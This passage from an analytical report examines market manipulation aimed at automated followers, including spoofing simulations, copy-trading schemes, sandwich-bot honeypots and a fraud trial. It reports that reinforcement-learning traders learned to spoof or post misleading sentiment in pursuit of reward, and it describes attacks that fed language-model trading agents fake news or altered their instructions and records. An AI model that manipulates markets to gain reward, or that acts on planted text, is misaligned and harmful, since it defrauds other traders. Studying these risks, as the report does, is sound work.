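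The best-known defendant is Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent trader whom the US Department of Justice charged with 22 criminal counts in April 2015. The charges concerned trading before the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American stock indexes lost about a trillion dollars and quickly recovered. Sarao allegedly used a program to place about $200 million in orders that seemed to bet on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before canceling them. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts his profit at $40 million. The futures regulator, the CFTC, held him responsible for significant imbalances in the order book, but later research cited by Wang and Wellman casts doubt on whether he caused the crash. Both can be true, because fake orders can distort an order book for hours without causing a crash.

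Large banks have spoofed as well. In September 2020 JPMorgan received a $920 million penalty for spoofing in the markets for metals and US Treasury futures.

### How a learning trader reads the book

Court cases show that spoofing happens but not how much it costs the traders it deceives, since nobody can rerun the same day without the fake orders. Wang and Wellman built a simulated market that can be run both with and without them. Either 28 or 65 traders buy and sell a single security over 10,000 time steps, and its underlying value fluctuates at random around a long-run average. Each trader has personal reasons to want more or less of the security, so traders can gain from trading with one another. On arriving, a trader gets an imprecise reading of the underlying value, is randomly assigned to buy or sell, and places an order for one unit.

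The "zero intelligence" traders bid a random profit margin below their estimate of what the unit is worth to them, or ask a random margin above it when selling. Some will accept the best price currently on offer if it gives them enough of that margin, but they learn nothing from the other orders in the book.

The heuristic belief learners introduced earlier start from the same estimate of value. For a buyer considering a price P, they then calculate

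chance of acceptance = A / (A + R)

A is the number of recent buy orders at P or less that led to a trade, plus the number of recent sell orders at P or less. R is the number of recent buy orders at P or more that failed. The learner then chooses the price that maximizes the chance of a trade times the profit from it.

Suppose a unit is worth 110 to a learner that is choosing between bids of 99 and 102. The table shows what happens when a spoofer adds a fake order to buy 200 units at 100.

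| Bid | Chance without the fake order | Expected profit | Chance with the fake order | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 7/10 = 70% | 7.7 | 7/210 = 3% | 0.4 |
| 102 | 8/10 = 80% | 6.4 | 8/10 = 80% | 6.4 |

The fake order raises the learner's bid from 99 to 102. The formula counts the order as 200 failed attempts to buy at 100, so it gives a bid of 99 almost no chance of success. But those 200 units are not evidence of what sellers will accept, because the spoofer would have withdrawn them rather than trade. The example counts each fake unit as a complete failure. In the simulation, an order counts as only a partial failure until it has waited for some time, but with 200 units, even a fiftieth of the full weight would be enough to change this learner's bid.

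### What the spoofer costs other traders

A spoof can only fool traders who read the order book, so Wang and Wellman first checked whether traders would choose to read it. They gave traders a choice of eleven strategies, seven zero-intelligence and four that learn from the order book, and searched for combinations in which no trader could gain by switching. They repeated the search in nine market environments, which differed in how much the security's value fluctuates and how precisely traders can observe it. The combinations they found included learning traders in almost every environment. The exceptions were small markets with large fluctuations and fairly precise observations, where old orders are a poor guide to the security's value and traders need them less.

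The spoofer then entered these markets at step 1,000 with a standing order to buy 200 units, which it kept just below the best bid. The real orders on each side of the book totaled about 12 units in the small market and 30 in the large one. For each combination of strategies, Wang and Wellman simulated 20,000 pairs of runs, one with the spoofer and one without. Arrivals, values and strategies were identical within a pair, so any difference was due to the fake orders.

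| Average result | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the learners' combined gains | −184 | −238 |
| Change in the other traders' combined gains | +19 | +40 |
| Manipulator's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |
| Manipulator's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |

Prices rose in every environment. The zero-intelligence traders benefited because learners paid more for what these traders sold, but they gained much less than the learners lost. The spoofer did not receive the difference, since its orders never traded in these runs. A higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers, so the missing surplus, 165 in the small market and 198 in the large one, must have been lost through worse matching, with units going to traders who valued them less. These losses were 0.9% and 0.5% of the maximum possible surplus in the two markets.

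A separate experiment measured the manipulator's profits. The manipulator bought one unit when the price was below the long-run average, either spoofed or waited for 1,000 steps, and then sold above the average. Spoofing added only about 4 to its profit, most of which it would have made anyway, but the increase was statistically significant in every environment. The gain was small because the manipulator held only one unit.

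The traders' responses to one another also affected how long the distortion lasted. When most traders were learners, the price difference tended to grow during trading, because each learner's higher bid confirmed the others' mistaken belief. The price was pulled back when most traders ignored the book and bid without regard to it. The distortion also faded toward the end of most runs, when traders had collected enough observations to rely on their own.

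### Why traders keep reading the book

Learners could avoid these losses by ignoring the order book. When Wang and Wellman let traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer chose to learn from the book, but some still did in most environments. These learners gain at least as much from the information in real orders as they lose to the fake ones. Each learner that switches to ignoring the book also weakens the effect of spoofing, which makes learning a little safer for the rest.

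The market therefore stays open to spoofing, and for a different reason than in Williams and Skrzypacz's model. Unlike the market maker there, these learners take every order at face value and merely decide whether reading the book pays on average. (Wang and Wellman separately test more cautious learners and an exchange that hides part of the book.)

Spoofing generally lowered the traders' total gains in these new equilibria. But even with the spoofer active, total gains were higher in markets with learners than in markets without them, so traders as a group would lose more by ignoring the order book than they lose to this spoofer. The result assumes that the spoofer follows one fixed strategy, reacts instantly so that its orders never trade by accident, and never pays a fine.

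### The effect of liquidity

The fake order in these simulations is huge compared with the real ones around it. It should matter less in a more liquid market, where people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a market maker to a market of 12 learners and 12 zero-intelligence traders. They varied the market's liquidity by changing how closely the market maker's orders clustered around the security's estimated value. They also tested three spoofers that placed the same fake buy order but set the price of the unit they wanted to sell in different ways. One always asked slightly more than its estimate of the value, one asked whatever price had worked best in trials, and one used reinforcement learning to set its price.

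Spoofing earned more and did more damage in illiquid markets. In the least liquid market, the spoofer's most profitable asking price was 140 price units above the estimated value. In the most liquid market, it was only 10 units above, and the spoofer behaved much like an ordinary trader, making many sales at a small profit.

The market maker's genuine offers protect learners in two ways. The learners' formula counts them as evidence that low bids can succeed, which offsets the apparent failure of the fake bids. They also compete with the spoofer's own offer, so even if the price rises, buyers trade with the market maker first unless the spoofer asks for less.

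In the more liquid markets, the simplest spoofer's fake order made learners bid too high, but the spoofer also sold to them so cheaply that they ended up better off. The two better-designed spoofers did not sell so cheaply, and they cost learners money in illiquid markets.

Gu and colleagues put a spoofer in every market, so their results show how much a spoofer can earn in each market, not how often spoofers would choose to enter. Williams and Skrzypacz predict the most spoofing in markets of intermediate liquidity.

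### Evidence from Canadian exchanges

Brogaard and colleagues looked for spoofing in records of 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. The records identify each trader by a code, so the researchers could find cases where one trader placed a real order on one side of the book, then a larger order on the other side, and canceled the larger order as soon as the real one had traded or been withdrawn. They found an average of 128 attempted spoofs per stock per day. The real order traded in five of these.

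These counts could be too high or too low. They may include some honest cancellations, because intent can't be determined from the records. The method also detects only fake orders that improve on the best price in the book, so it would have missed Wang and Wellman's spoofer, which always keeps its orders just behind the best price.

The prediction that spoofing would be most common at intermediate liquidity held when liquidity was measured by trading volume, but not when it was measured by the cost of trading. Spoofing generally increased with that cost, which is highest in illiquid stocks.

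Spoofing was also associated with volatile prices and expensive trading, but this alone doesn't show that it caused them, because spoofers may prefer stocks that are already volatile. To test for causation, Brogaard and colleagues used announcements by the SEC, the American securities regulator, of legal action over market manipulation. Nearly half of the companies were also listed in the United States, so American law could apply to trading in their shares even on Canadian exchanges. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing in these stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations compared with stocks listed only in Canada.

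From this drop, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing raises the effective spread, a measure of what traders actually pay to trade, by 65%. It also raises the estimated errors in prices by 26% and minute-to-minute volatility by 12%. These results contradict the idea that manipulators merely attract informed traders who make prices more accurate.

The estimates assume that the announcements affected these markets only by discouraging spoofing. But the announcements dealt with manipulation in general, and one example was a case about inflating the share prices of very small companies. If the announcements also discouraged other kinds of manipulation, the estimates for spoofing include some of the harm those caused. The plain correlations are less than half as large as these estimates. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing is associated with a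 28% higher effective spread. Harm from spoofing seems likely, but its size is uncertain. The study also doesn't separate automated followers from human ones.

The Dodd-Frank Act may have deterred spoofing. After the US Senate passed it on May 20, 2010, successful spoofs in the stocks with an American listing fell by 1.26 standard deviations relative to the others. However, the records begin on May 3, so the period before the vote is less than three weeks long and includes the Flash Crash.

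### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

A deterrent works on people who know that they are spoofing, but a program can also learn to manipulate a market through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) refers to his earlier study of a market where other traders read the order book. A trader trained this way discovered that spoofing was its most profitable strategy. According to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), the trader only had to be able to place and cancel limit orders.

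Cartea and colleagues work out when this should happen. Suppose a market maker holds more shares than it wants. It can sell them immediately at the bid, or offer them at the higher ask and wait. Waiting works better when buy orders dominate the book. On Nasdaq in April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price then had a 19% chance of trading within a second, compared with 13% when the two sides were balanced. A large buy order can create this imbalance. If an algorithm happens to place one, its next offer to sell trades sooner, and the reward makes it more likely to repeat the whole sequence.

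Whether the algorithm keeps doing this depends on how heavily its reward function penalizes unwanted shares. If the penalty is very light, the algorithm is better off buying more, and if it is very heavy, it is better off selling at once. Cartea and colleagues prove that the algorithm learns to manipulate for a range of penalties in between. The main condition is that offers to sell trade more readily than offers to buy when buyers dominate the book, and the other way round when sellers do. Apple, Amazon and Intel shares all met the conditions over periods of half a second, one second and five seconds. The incentive disappears as the gap between bid and ask shrinks to zero, because waiting for a better price then gains nothing.

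The proof shows that such reward functions exist, not that trading firms use them. It also assumes that other traders react to an artificial imbalance as they do to any other. The Nasdaq figures, however, come from everyday trading, where many imbalances reflect real demand. If traders could tell the difference, the reward for manipulation would shrink. Having several learning algorithms in the same market doesn't necessarily help. Cartea and colleagues find that algorithms that learn while trading with one another come to exploit each other's large orders instead of canceling them out.

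Manipulation can also be profitable without fake orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) trains a program in a market where prices respond strongly to small trades and only a little more to large ones. In the paper's main example, ten purchases of one share each raise the price ten times as much as a single purchase would, but selling all ten shares at once lowers it by only 1.26 times as much as a single purchase raises it. A trader can therefore profit by buying gradually to push the price up and then selling everything at once, if direct trading costs are low enough. The pricing rule is the follower here, because it responds to every purchase as if it carried information, regardless of who makes it.

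The program learned this pattern from 500 practice rounds without being given the rule. When random price movements were moderate, it earned more than a conventional method that knew the form of the rule but had to estimate its numbers from data. The conventional method did better when prices were calm, and neither made a reliable profit when prices were very volatile. Some of the program's success may come from a term in its reward that directly favors buying during the round. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that term, the program sold first instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a program can learn to carry out such a scheme than that it will find one without help.

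### Learning to mislead through posts

Byrd's 2025 experiment gave a learning trader a second way to influence others, through social media posts. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and an index fund. Every 30 seconds or so, the learner chose how much to buy or sell and picked a number between −1 and 1 to set the mood of a post about the stock. A small language model then wrote the post. Another trader read a random sample of recent posts about once a minute, classified each as positive, negative or neutral, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. The other posts in the feed were simulated posts by analysts and traders, so the learner's posts looked like more independent opinions.

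Byrd rewarded the learner only for increasing the value of its portfolio and never told it what effect the numbers had. When the learner controlled the posts, its average daily profit rose by about 50%, from $533 to $803, and its profit increased for seven of the nine securities. The trader that followed the posts lost 14% more on average.

Byrd's experiment shows a plausible route to unintended manipulation, but the 50% figure is not a reliable estimate of its effect. The follower's loss grew from about $17 to $20 a day, which accounts for very little of the learner's extra $270. Most of that money must have come from the replayed orders, and real traders would have reacted to the price movements instead of trading exactly as they had on the original day. The results also varied by roughly $1,900 between trials, with 180 trials in each condition. Unless most of that variation reflects differences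 between trading days that both conditions share, chance alone could produce a gap of $270. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hours of trading that the learner had trained on.

### False signals and language-model traders

Trading agents built on language models read news, posts and analysts' opinions as well as prices, so a manipulator has more kinds of evidence to fake. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two such agents, which started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks in a replay of one month. One agent chose which tools to use, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The researchers fed them invented news and matching social media posts but left the prices unchanged.

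The flexible agent earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with the false stories. It faces the same trade-off as the learners in Wang and Wellman's market. Outside information helps when it is genuine, but an agent that can't recognize fakes does worse than if it had ignored outside information altogether.

Yan and colleagues also attacked the agents directly, by rewriting their instructions or altering their records. An attacker has to get into the system to do this, but a manipulator can publish a false story without any access to the agent. The table compares monthly returns.

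| What the attacker changes | Flexible agent, before | Flexible agent, after | Fixed-sequence agent, before | Fixed-sequence agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | 11.6% | 5.3% | Not given | 5.8% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Its stored record of past trades | 7.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | −0.2% |
| The holdings reported to it | 7.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% | −61.0% |

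The fixed-sequence agent had the largest loss because it kept receiving a report that it still owned shares it had already sold. It sold them repeatedly and built up a huge short position in a rising market. Better judgment about other traders' behavior would not have prevented the loss.

Yan and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that a fixed sequence partly protects an agent from false news. The agent's 5.8% return under attack has no matching run with genuine news for comparison, and it is several times what the same type of agent earned in the undisturbed runs. The test also covered only one month of trading, so the result could owe a lot to luck.

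*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys other experiments, several of which found that false information often gets through. In one, AutoRedTrader, an attacking system wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 27% changed the trade. Another, *Fin-Bias*, comes closer to staged behavior by an informed actor. It found that language models largely copy whatever analyst rating appears in a report, even if the rating is fake.

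*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines what happens when many such agents react together. Wang and Saxena gave a trading position to three language models from different developers, and all three sold everything after a single fake headline. The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market of 400 agents that made the same decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The agents all received the headline at about the same time, and each sold its whole position in one order. A market whose agents read different sources or sold gradually would have more time to absorb the sales.

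A manipulator doesn't need a false headline if the agents also treat falling prices as a reason to sell. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 such agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. In principle, a spoofer could start such a fall and the agents' selling would deepen it. But these experiments used false news or real price declines, so they are only indirect evidence of how a language model would respond to fake orders in an order book.

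A manipulator may not need fake orders against such agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines an attacker that only publishes false information, while the agents that believe it place genuine orders. Together, these orders create the pressure that a spoofer tries to fake, and algorithms that follow the order book would be responding to real demand or real selling. None of the agents intends to cancel, so a rule against spoofing would not apply to their orders. If they used limit orders, placing and canceling them in unison could also make one side of the book look deeper than it is. The study doesn't test this, because its agent places only market orders. Its simulation also leaves out the effect of the agents' own trades on the price, so it can't show how many agents it would take to cause a crash.

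## Copy trading: staged trades and staged track records

A spoofer places orders that it never intends to fill. Copy traders rely on completed trades by accounts that have made money, and these look harder to fake. Public blockchains make such trades easy to follow because they record each one under a wallet address, usually without revealing who owns the wallet.

### Bots that follow suspected insiders

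The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, searched Polymarket's records for signs of inside knowledge. It concentrated on long shots, defined as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less on a contract that pays $1. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win. The group's April 2026 report, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, found that long shots won 14% of the time across the site, but 52% of the time on military and defense events. In the hours before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, bettors placed 19 long shots, totaling $164,292, on contracts for the correct day. Eight wallets made a combined profit of $1.8 million.

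A follow-up report, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), covered 78,496 long shots and the 12,355 wallets that placed them. It sorted the wallets into 760 bots, 3,278 high-volume "whales", 7,761 small bettors and 556 "Orcas", the wallets most likely to belong to insiders. An Orca bets on only one or two kinds of market and wins at least 75% of its long shots. The 152 Orcas in military markets had won more than $8 million between them.

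*Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) gives their average win rate as 97.2%. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group chose these wallets partly for winning, and a few wallets among thousands will have excellent records by luck. The 52% figure is better evidence of inside knowledge because it also counts losing bets. The profile also misses some suspects. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier charged in April 2026 with using classified information to bet on Polymarket, built up his position more slowly and is not among the 152.

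The evidence of copying comes from the order in which wallets bet. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes whales and bots taking the same positions as Orcas, after the Orcas had bet, around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. In 2025, a large trader bet $100,000 alongside the bot that made the $200,000 copycat bet. The order of the bets doesn't prove that one caused the other, because a bot might have reacted to the price or to a rumor that the Orca had also heard. The bots lost 1% on average while the Orcas gained 132%, but the bots' average includes many bets unrelated to Orcas.

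Some software is designed to follow other bettors. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that certain AI bots look for patterns of possible insider trading and alert traders to bet in the same markets. An add-on for AI agents, *polymarket copytrading* on skills.sh, checks for trades by chosen wallets every two seconds and buys a fixed fraction of whatever they buy, up to a limit. It doesn't estimate how confident the other bettor is, and it copies only purchases, so the follower still holds its shares after the watched wallet sells.

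A follower of this kind can copy some staged bets and still profit. Suppose it copies military long shots at 35 cents, and that genuine ones win 52% of the time while staged ones win 14% of the time, the rate for long shots in general. Copying breaks even when about 45% of the bets are staged. If the original bet has pushed the price up to 45 cents, copying breaks even when about 18% are staged.

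### The missing case of a staged insider bet

No documented case of a staged insider bet on Polymarket seems to exist, although insider bets are easy to imitate. A new account that makes a large bet on an unlikely event looks like an insider whether or not its owner knows anything. An owner who already held the same contract in another account could then sell it to copy traders at a higher price, and would profit if that gain exceeded the loss on the conspicuous bet.

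The nearest candidate for a staged trade dates from mid-March, when rumors spread online that an AI clone had replaced the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to Briefly's *Fake or real, the "inside traders" on Polymarket are great engagement bait*, a newly created account spent more than $177,000 on shares, at 4.7 cents each, that would pay almost $3.8 million if he was out of office by the end of the month. Other bettors noticed, but the stake's value later fell to about $1,889, according to AllMind AI's summary of the same story. There is no evidence that the bet was staged. Someone who believed the rumor would have acted the same way, and a manipulator would have had to earn more than $175,000 elsewhere to make a profit.

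Polymarket itself has staged bets for human viewers. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) analyzed more than 1,100 videos and found that the company had paid dozens of mostly college-age creators to film fake trades, and sometimes fake wins, on near-perfect copies of its website. More than 50 accounts on the real site made one of the bets shown in the videos, and all of them lost. A bot that reads the blockchain would not have detected the filmed trades, because they took place only on the copies.

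David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, warns that armies and intelligence agencies can also monitor the wallets that traders watch. If they do, a government planning an attack has a reason to place misleading bets, and it would not care whether it lost money on them.

### How manipulators attract copiers to meme coins

The evidence of staging is much stronger in the meme coin market. It has become hard for an admired trader to openly launch a coin, buy it and sell it to copiers, as in the simple trick described at the beginning. Pump.fun, the largest launch site for meme coins on Solana, shows every trade and large holding and labels the wallet that created the coin, so copiers can avoid a coin if its creator owns much of it.

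Luo and colleagues therefore consider a manipulator who controls many wallets. One has a profitable history, so tracking platforms include it in their published lists. The manipulator buys a coin at or just after its launch, when it is cheapest, and spreads the purchases over Sybil wallets so that no single holding looks suspicious. Wash trading and automated comments then make the coin seem popular. Once copiers have bought in, the manipulator's wallets sell to them. Luo and colleagues treat this as nearly a zero-sum game between the manipulator and the copiers.

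The Sybil wallets hide who owns the coin. They also look to a follower like separate buyers who each had a reason to buy, so the follower counts one person's decision several times.

A profitable trading history can mislead even if every trade in it is real. Tracking platforms rank wallets by returns or number of trades, so a manipulator with many wallets needs only one that does well. Suppose a thousand wallets each make ten random trades, and each trade has an even chance of making money. On average, about one wallet will profit on all ten, and a copier who sees only that wallet will conclude that its owner is good at picking coins. Honest traders also produce lucky records, but only a manipulator can choose which wallet to promote after seeing the results.

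### What 6,000 coins show

Luo and colleagues looked for four kinds of bot in the trading records and comments of 6,000 coins. They compared coins with and without each kind of bot by how high the price peaked relative to the launch price, and by how long after that peak the money available for trading fell to a tenth of its peak level.

| Kind of bot | What it does | Sign used to detect it | How common | Coins with the bot |
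|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle | Buys for the creator through other wallets | Another wallet buys in the same block as the launch | About a quarter of coins | Slightly lower peaks and faster collapses |
| Sniper | Buys within about two seconds of the launch | Another wallet buys in the next five blocks | Widespread | Almost no difference |
| Bump | Buys and sells equal amounts to make the coin look active | Many reversed trades, little change in the wallet's holding | Rarer than comment bots | Higher peaks, slower collapses |
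| Comment | Posts generic hype | A language model labels more than one comment as automated | More common than bump bots | Higher peaks, slower collapses |

Luo and colleagues conclude that bundle and sniper bots mainly shift profits from slower traders to early buyers, without changing a coin's overall performance. That is plausible, but neither measure tracks what any trader earned. Even when a coin reaches a high peak, everyone who bought near the top can lose heavily, so the weak link between these bots and returns doesn't mean the bots are harmless to copiers.

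The better performance of coins with bump and comment bots is also hard to interpret. Fake activity may well attract buyers. But a successful coin also draws more comments and traders, which makes the detection rules more likely to flag it. Two suspicious comments are enough to mark a coin, regardless of how many comments it has in total.

The counts measure suspicious behavior, which isn't always manipulation. The rule for sniper bots includes any fast buyer, even one with no interest in being copied. The rule for bundle bots misses creators who spread their purchases over a longer period. Luo and colleagues say these gradual purchases are much harder to detect, so the true share of coins whose creators secretly hold large amounts could be well above a quarter.

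### The imitation penalty

Copying is expensive even when the admired trader is honest, because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Pump.fun sets its prices by a formula. It keeps a reserve of X units of SOL, Solana's own currency, and Y coins, and the product of the two always equals a constant k. (Both reserves include a fixed amount that exists only in the formula.) A buyer who takes q coins out must therefore put in

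k/(Y − q) − k/Y = kq / (Y(Y − q))

Suppose the reserves are 100 SOL and 1,000 coins, so k is 100,000. The admired trader buys 100 coins for 11.11 SOL. The copier immediately buys another 100, but because only 900 coins are left in the reserve, they cost 13.89 SOL, or 25% more. In general, the copier pays Y/(Y − 2q) times as much as the trader. If each bought 10 coins, the difference would be only 2%, because the penalty grows with the size of the trades relative to the reserve.

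The copier also sells second, after the trader's sale has lowered the price. The table shows what each earns if other people buy some coins in the meantime and keep them. It leaves out the site's 1% fee.

| Coins that others buy before the sale | Trader's return | Copier's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | +25% | −20% |
| 100 | +61% | 0% |
| 200 | +114% | +29% |

In the middle row, the trader picked a coin that other people wanted and made 61%, but someone who instantly copied every move made nothing. Luo and colleagues prove that under this formula an immediate copier earns less than the trader for any sequence of purchases and sales, provided that the trader doesn't change plans because of the copier.

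The first row shows how copiers can create the track record that attracted them. Nobody else wanted the coin, and the trader's gain of 2.78 SOL equals the copier's loss. With four copiers who each buy 100 coins, the trader's return rises from 25% to 200%. In the public record, this profit looks the same as one that came from good judgment. A larger following improves the record, and the better record attracts more followers. This can happen to an honest trader who doesn't know why his results have improved.

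On past data, the wallets picked by Luo and colleagues' proposed selection system earned an average of 14% per coin, while a copier would have earned an estimated 3%. The wallets picked by their conventional statistical models also made money, but copying them would have lost money. At a 3% margin, one additional staged round with a 20% loss, as in the first row, cancels the copier's profit from almost seven average rounds.

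### Bots that copy pending transactions

A copy trader suffers the penalty because it acts after the trader it follows. Other bots avoid the penalty by acting first. On some blockchains, a transaction is visible for a few seconds before it takes effect. In that time, a bot can send its own version and get it processed first, and the original trader loses the opportunity.

*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program, built to measure the danger. The program takes a profitable pending transaction, makes a copy that sends the proceeds to the program's operator, and tests the copy on the operator's own machine. Nobody has to work out what the transaction does or why it makes money. Simple copying programs already existed, and traders had learned to block them by restricting who could use their code. The new program could get around many of these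 restrictions and took 0.07 seconds on average to prepare a copy.

Qin and colleagues replayed the year to July 2022 and estimated that the program could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain. Nearly two-fifths of the total, $73.74 million, would have come from copying 35 known attacks on financial applications. In those cases the program would have taken the money instead of the attackers, and a well-meaning operator could have returned it to the victims.

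The estimates are best read as an upper limit for that period. Nobody earned this money with the program, and the calculation assumes its operator could always get the copy processed first. Rival copiers would have competed for the same transactions and bid up the price of going first. Ethereum has also changed since then. Specialist firms now assemble most of its blocks, and validators, who approve new blocks, choose among them.

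Sandwich bots react to pending transactions without copying them exactly. When a bot sees that somebody is about to buy a coin, it buys first, lets the other purchase raise the price, and then sells. In the example above, a bot that buys 100 coins ahead of someone else's purchase of 100 makes 25%, and the other buyer pays 13.89 SOL instead of 11.11.

These bots are followers too, since they treat a pending order as evidence of what its owner is about to do, so they can be baited. In June 2026 a well-known sandwich bot called JaredFromSubway lost about $7.5 million this way. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* explains that an attacker had built a fake market that seemed to offer profitable trades. When the bot made those trades, it gave the attacker's software permission to move its funds. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* mentions that the bait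 included small wins for the bot, so the attacker had staged a track record as well as an opportunity. According to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*, Blockaid ruled out a stolen key or a flaw in any widely used financial protocol.

### Is it fraud to mislead a bot?

An American court considered this question in the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at MIT. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes the court's account. In April 2023 the brothers placed eight bait transactions on Ethereum, and sandwich bots arranged their own trades around them. The brothers, who also ran validators, sent false data to a relay, the software that passes proposed blocks to validators, and so obtained the contents of the block before it was final. They then substituted their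 own transactions for the ones the bots' trades depended on. The bots' owners lost about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds.

Federal prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money. ForkLog quotes one prosecutor, Danielle Marie Kudla, as telling the jury that no specific law covers blockchain fraud but that people may not lie and deceive others for gain, whether by phone, online or on Ethereum. At a later hearing, described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors identified two deceptions: changing the bait from a purchase to a sale after the bots had responded to it, and using the invalid signature to get the relay to reveal the block.

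The defense called the scheme a legitimate trading strategy. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, told the court that nothing in the bait transactions promised the bots that the trades would execute in a particular order. He also cited the case of Avraham Eisenberg, whose fraud charges had failed the year before. Eisenberg had tricked the lending platform Mango Markets into letting him borrow millions of dollars against nearly worthless collateral. Peter Van Valkenburgh of the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, who supported the brothers, worried more broadly that the government's theory would let it impose its own code of conduct on validators (Toon, *Code is Law*, 2026).

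The jury deliberated for three days after a three-week trial but could not reach a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). The jurors had repeatedly asked what terms such as "misleading" meant. FindLaw noted after the mistrial that two of the three alleged victims had neither come forward nor been identified, so the bots' owners were of limited help in settling whether anyone had been deceived.

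On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers and closed the case, so there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person or system that receives it. The data sent to the relay was false, but the relay never checked it and would have released the block anyway. Chowdhary quotes Clarke as writing that the falsehood "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also found no misrepresentations in the trades, and that the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

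Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had broken some other law. Her decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning shows that staged behavior can be hard to prosecute as fraud, because a trade can mislead a bot without stating anything false. The ban on spoofing avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the order, but no comparable rule covered the bait on Ethereum.

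The ruling leaves room for other cases where someone deceives software. If a seller reports false sales figures and a shopping agent buys because of them, the seller has made a false statement that changed what the agent did. A manipulator who makes a real purchase hoping that bots will copy it has made no such statement, so a fraud charge would be harder to prove.

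## Whether language-model agents follow the crowd

Two careful experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much other agents' choices sway language models. In one, the models relied on their own information more than finance professionals did and never joined a herd. In the other, they followed the crowd to arbitrary favorites far more than people do.

### A trading experiment without herds

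Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a laboratory experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight participants take turns trading an asset with a computerized market maker. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each participant has a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. In every round, all the participants state what they would do with each signal. The computer then selects one of them, draws that person's signal and carries out the matching choice. The others see the trade and the new price but not the signal.

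Asking participants how they would trade on each color makes cascades directly visible. A participant who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either color is ignoring it. Buying on either color counts as herding if the earlier trades were mostly purchases, and as trading against the crowd if they were mostly sales.

Hansen and Lee gave these instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. They ran three versions of the market. In the first, the price moves after each trade to the asset's expected value, so following one's own signal is always best. In the second, the market maker assumes that only about 14% of trades come from informed traders and moves the price very little. After a run of purchases, the asset can be worth more than its price even to someone with a bad signal, so herding can be the best choice.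 The third recreates the basic cascade model by keeping the price at 50, so everyone should buy once purchases outnumber sales by two.

| Decision | Price adjusts fully: professionals | Price adjusts fully: models | Price adjusts slowly: professionals | Price adjusts slowly: models | Fixed price: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Follows signal for one color, stays out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
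| Makes the same trade on either color | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stays out on either color | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.2% |

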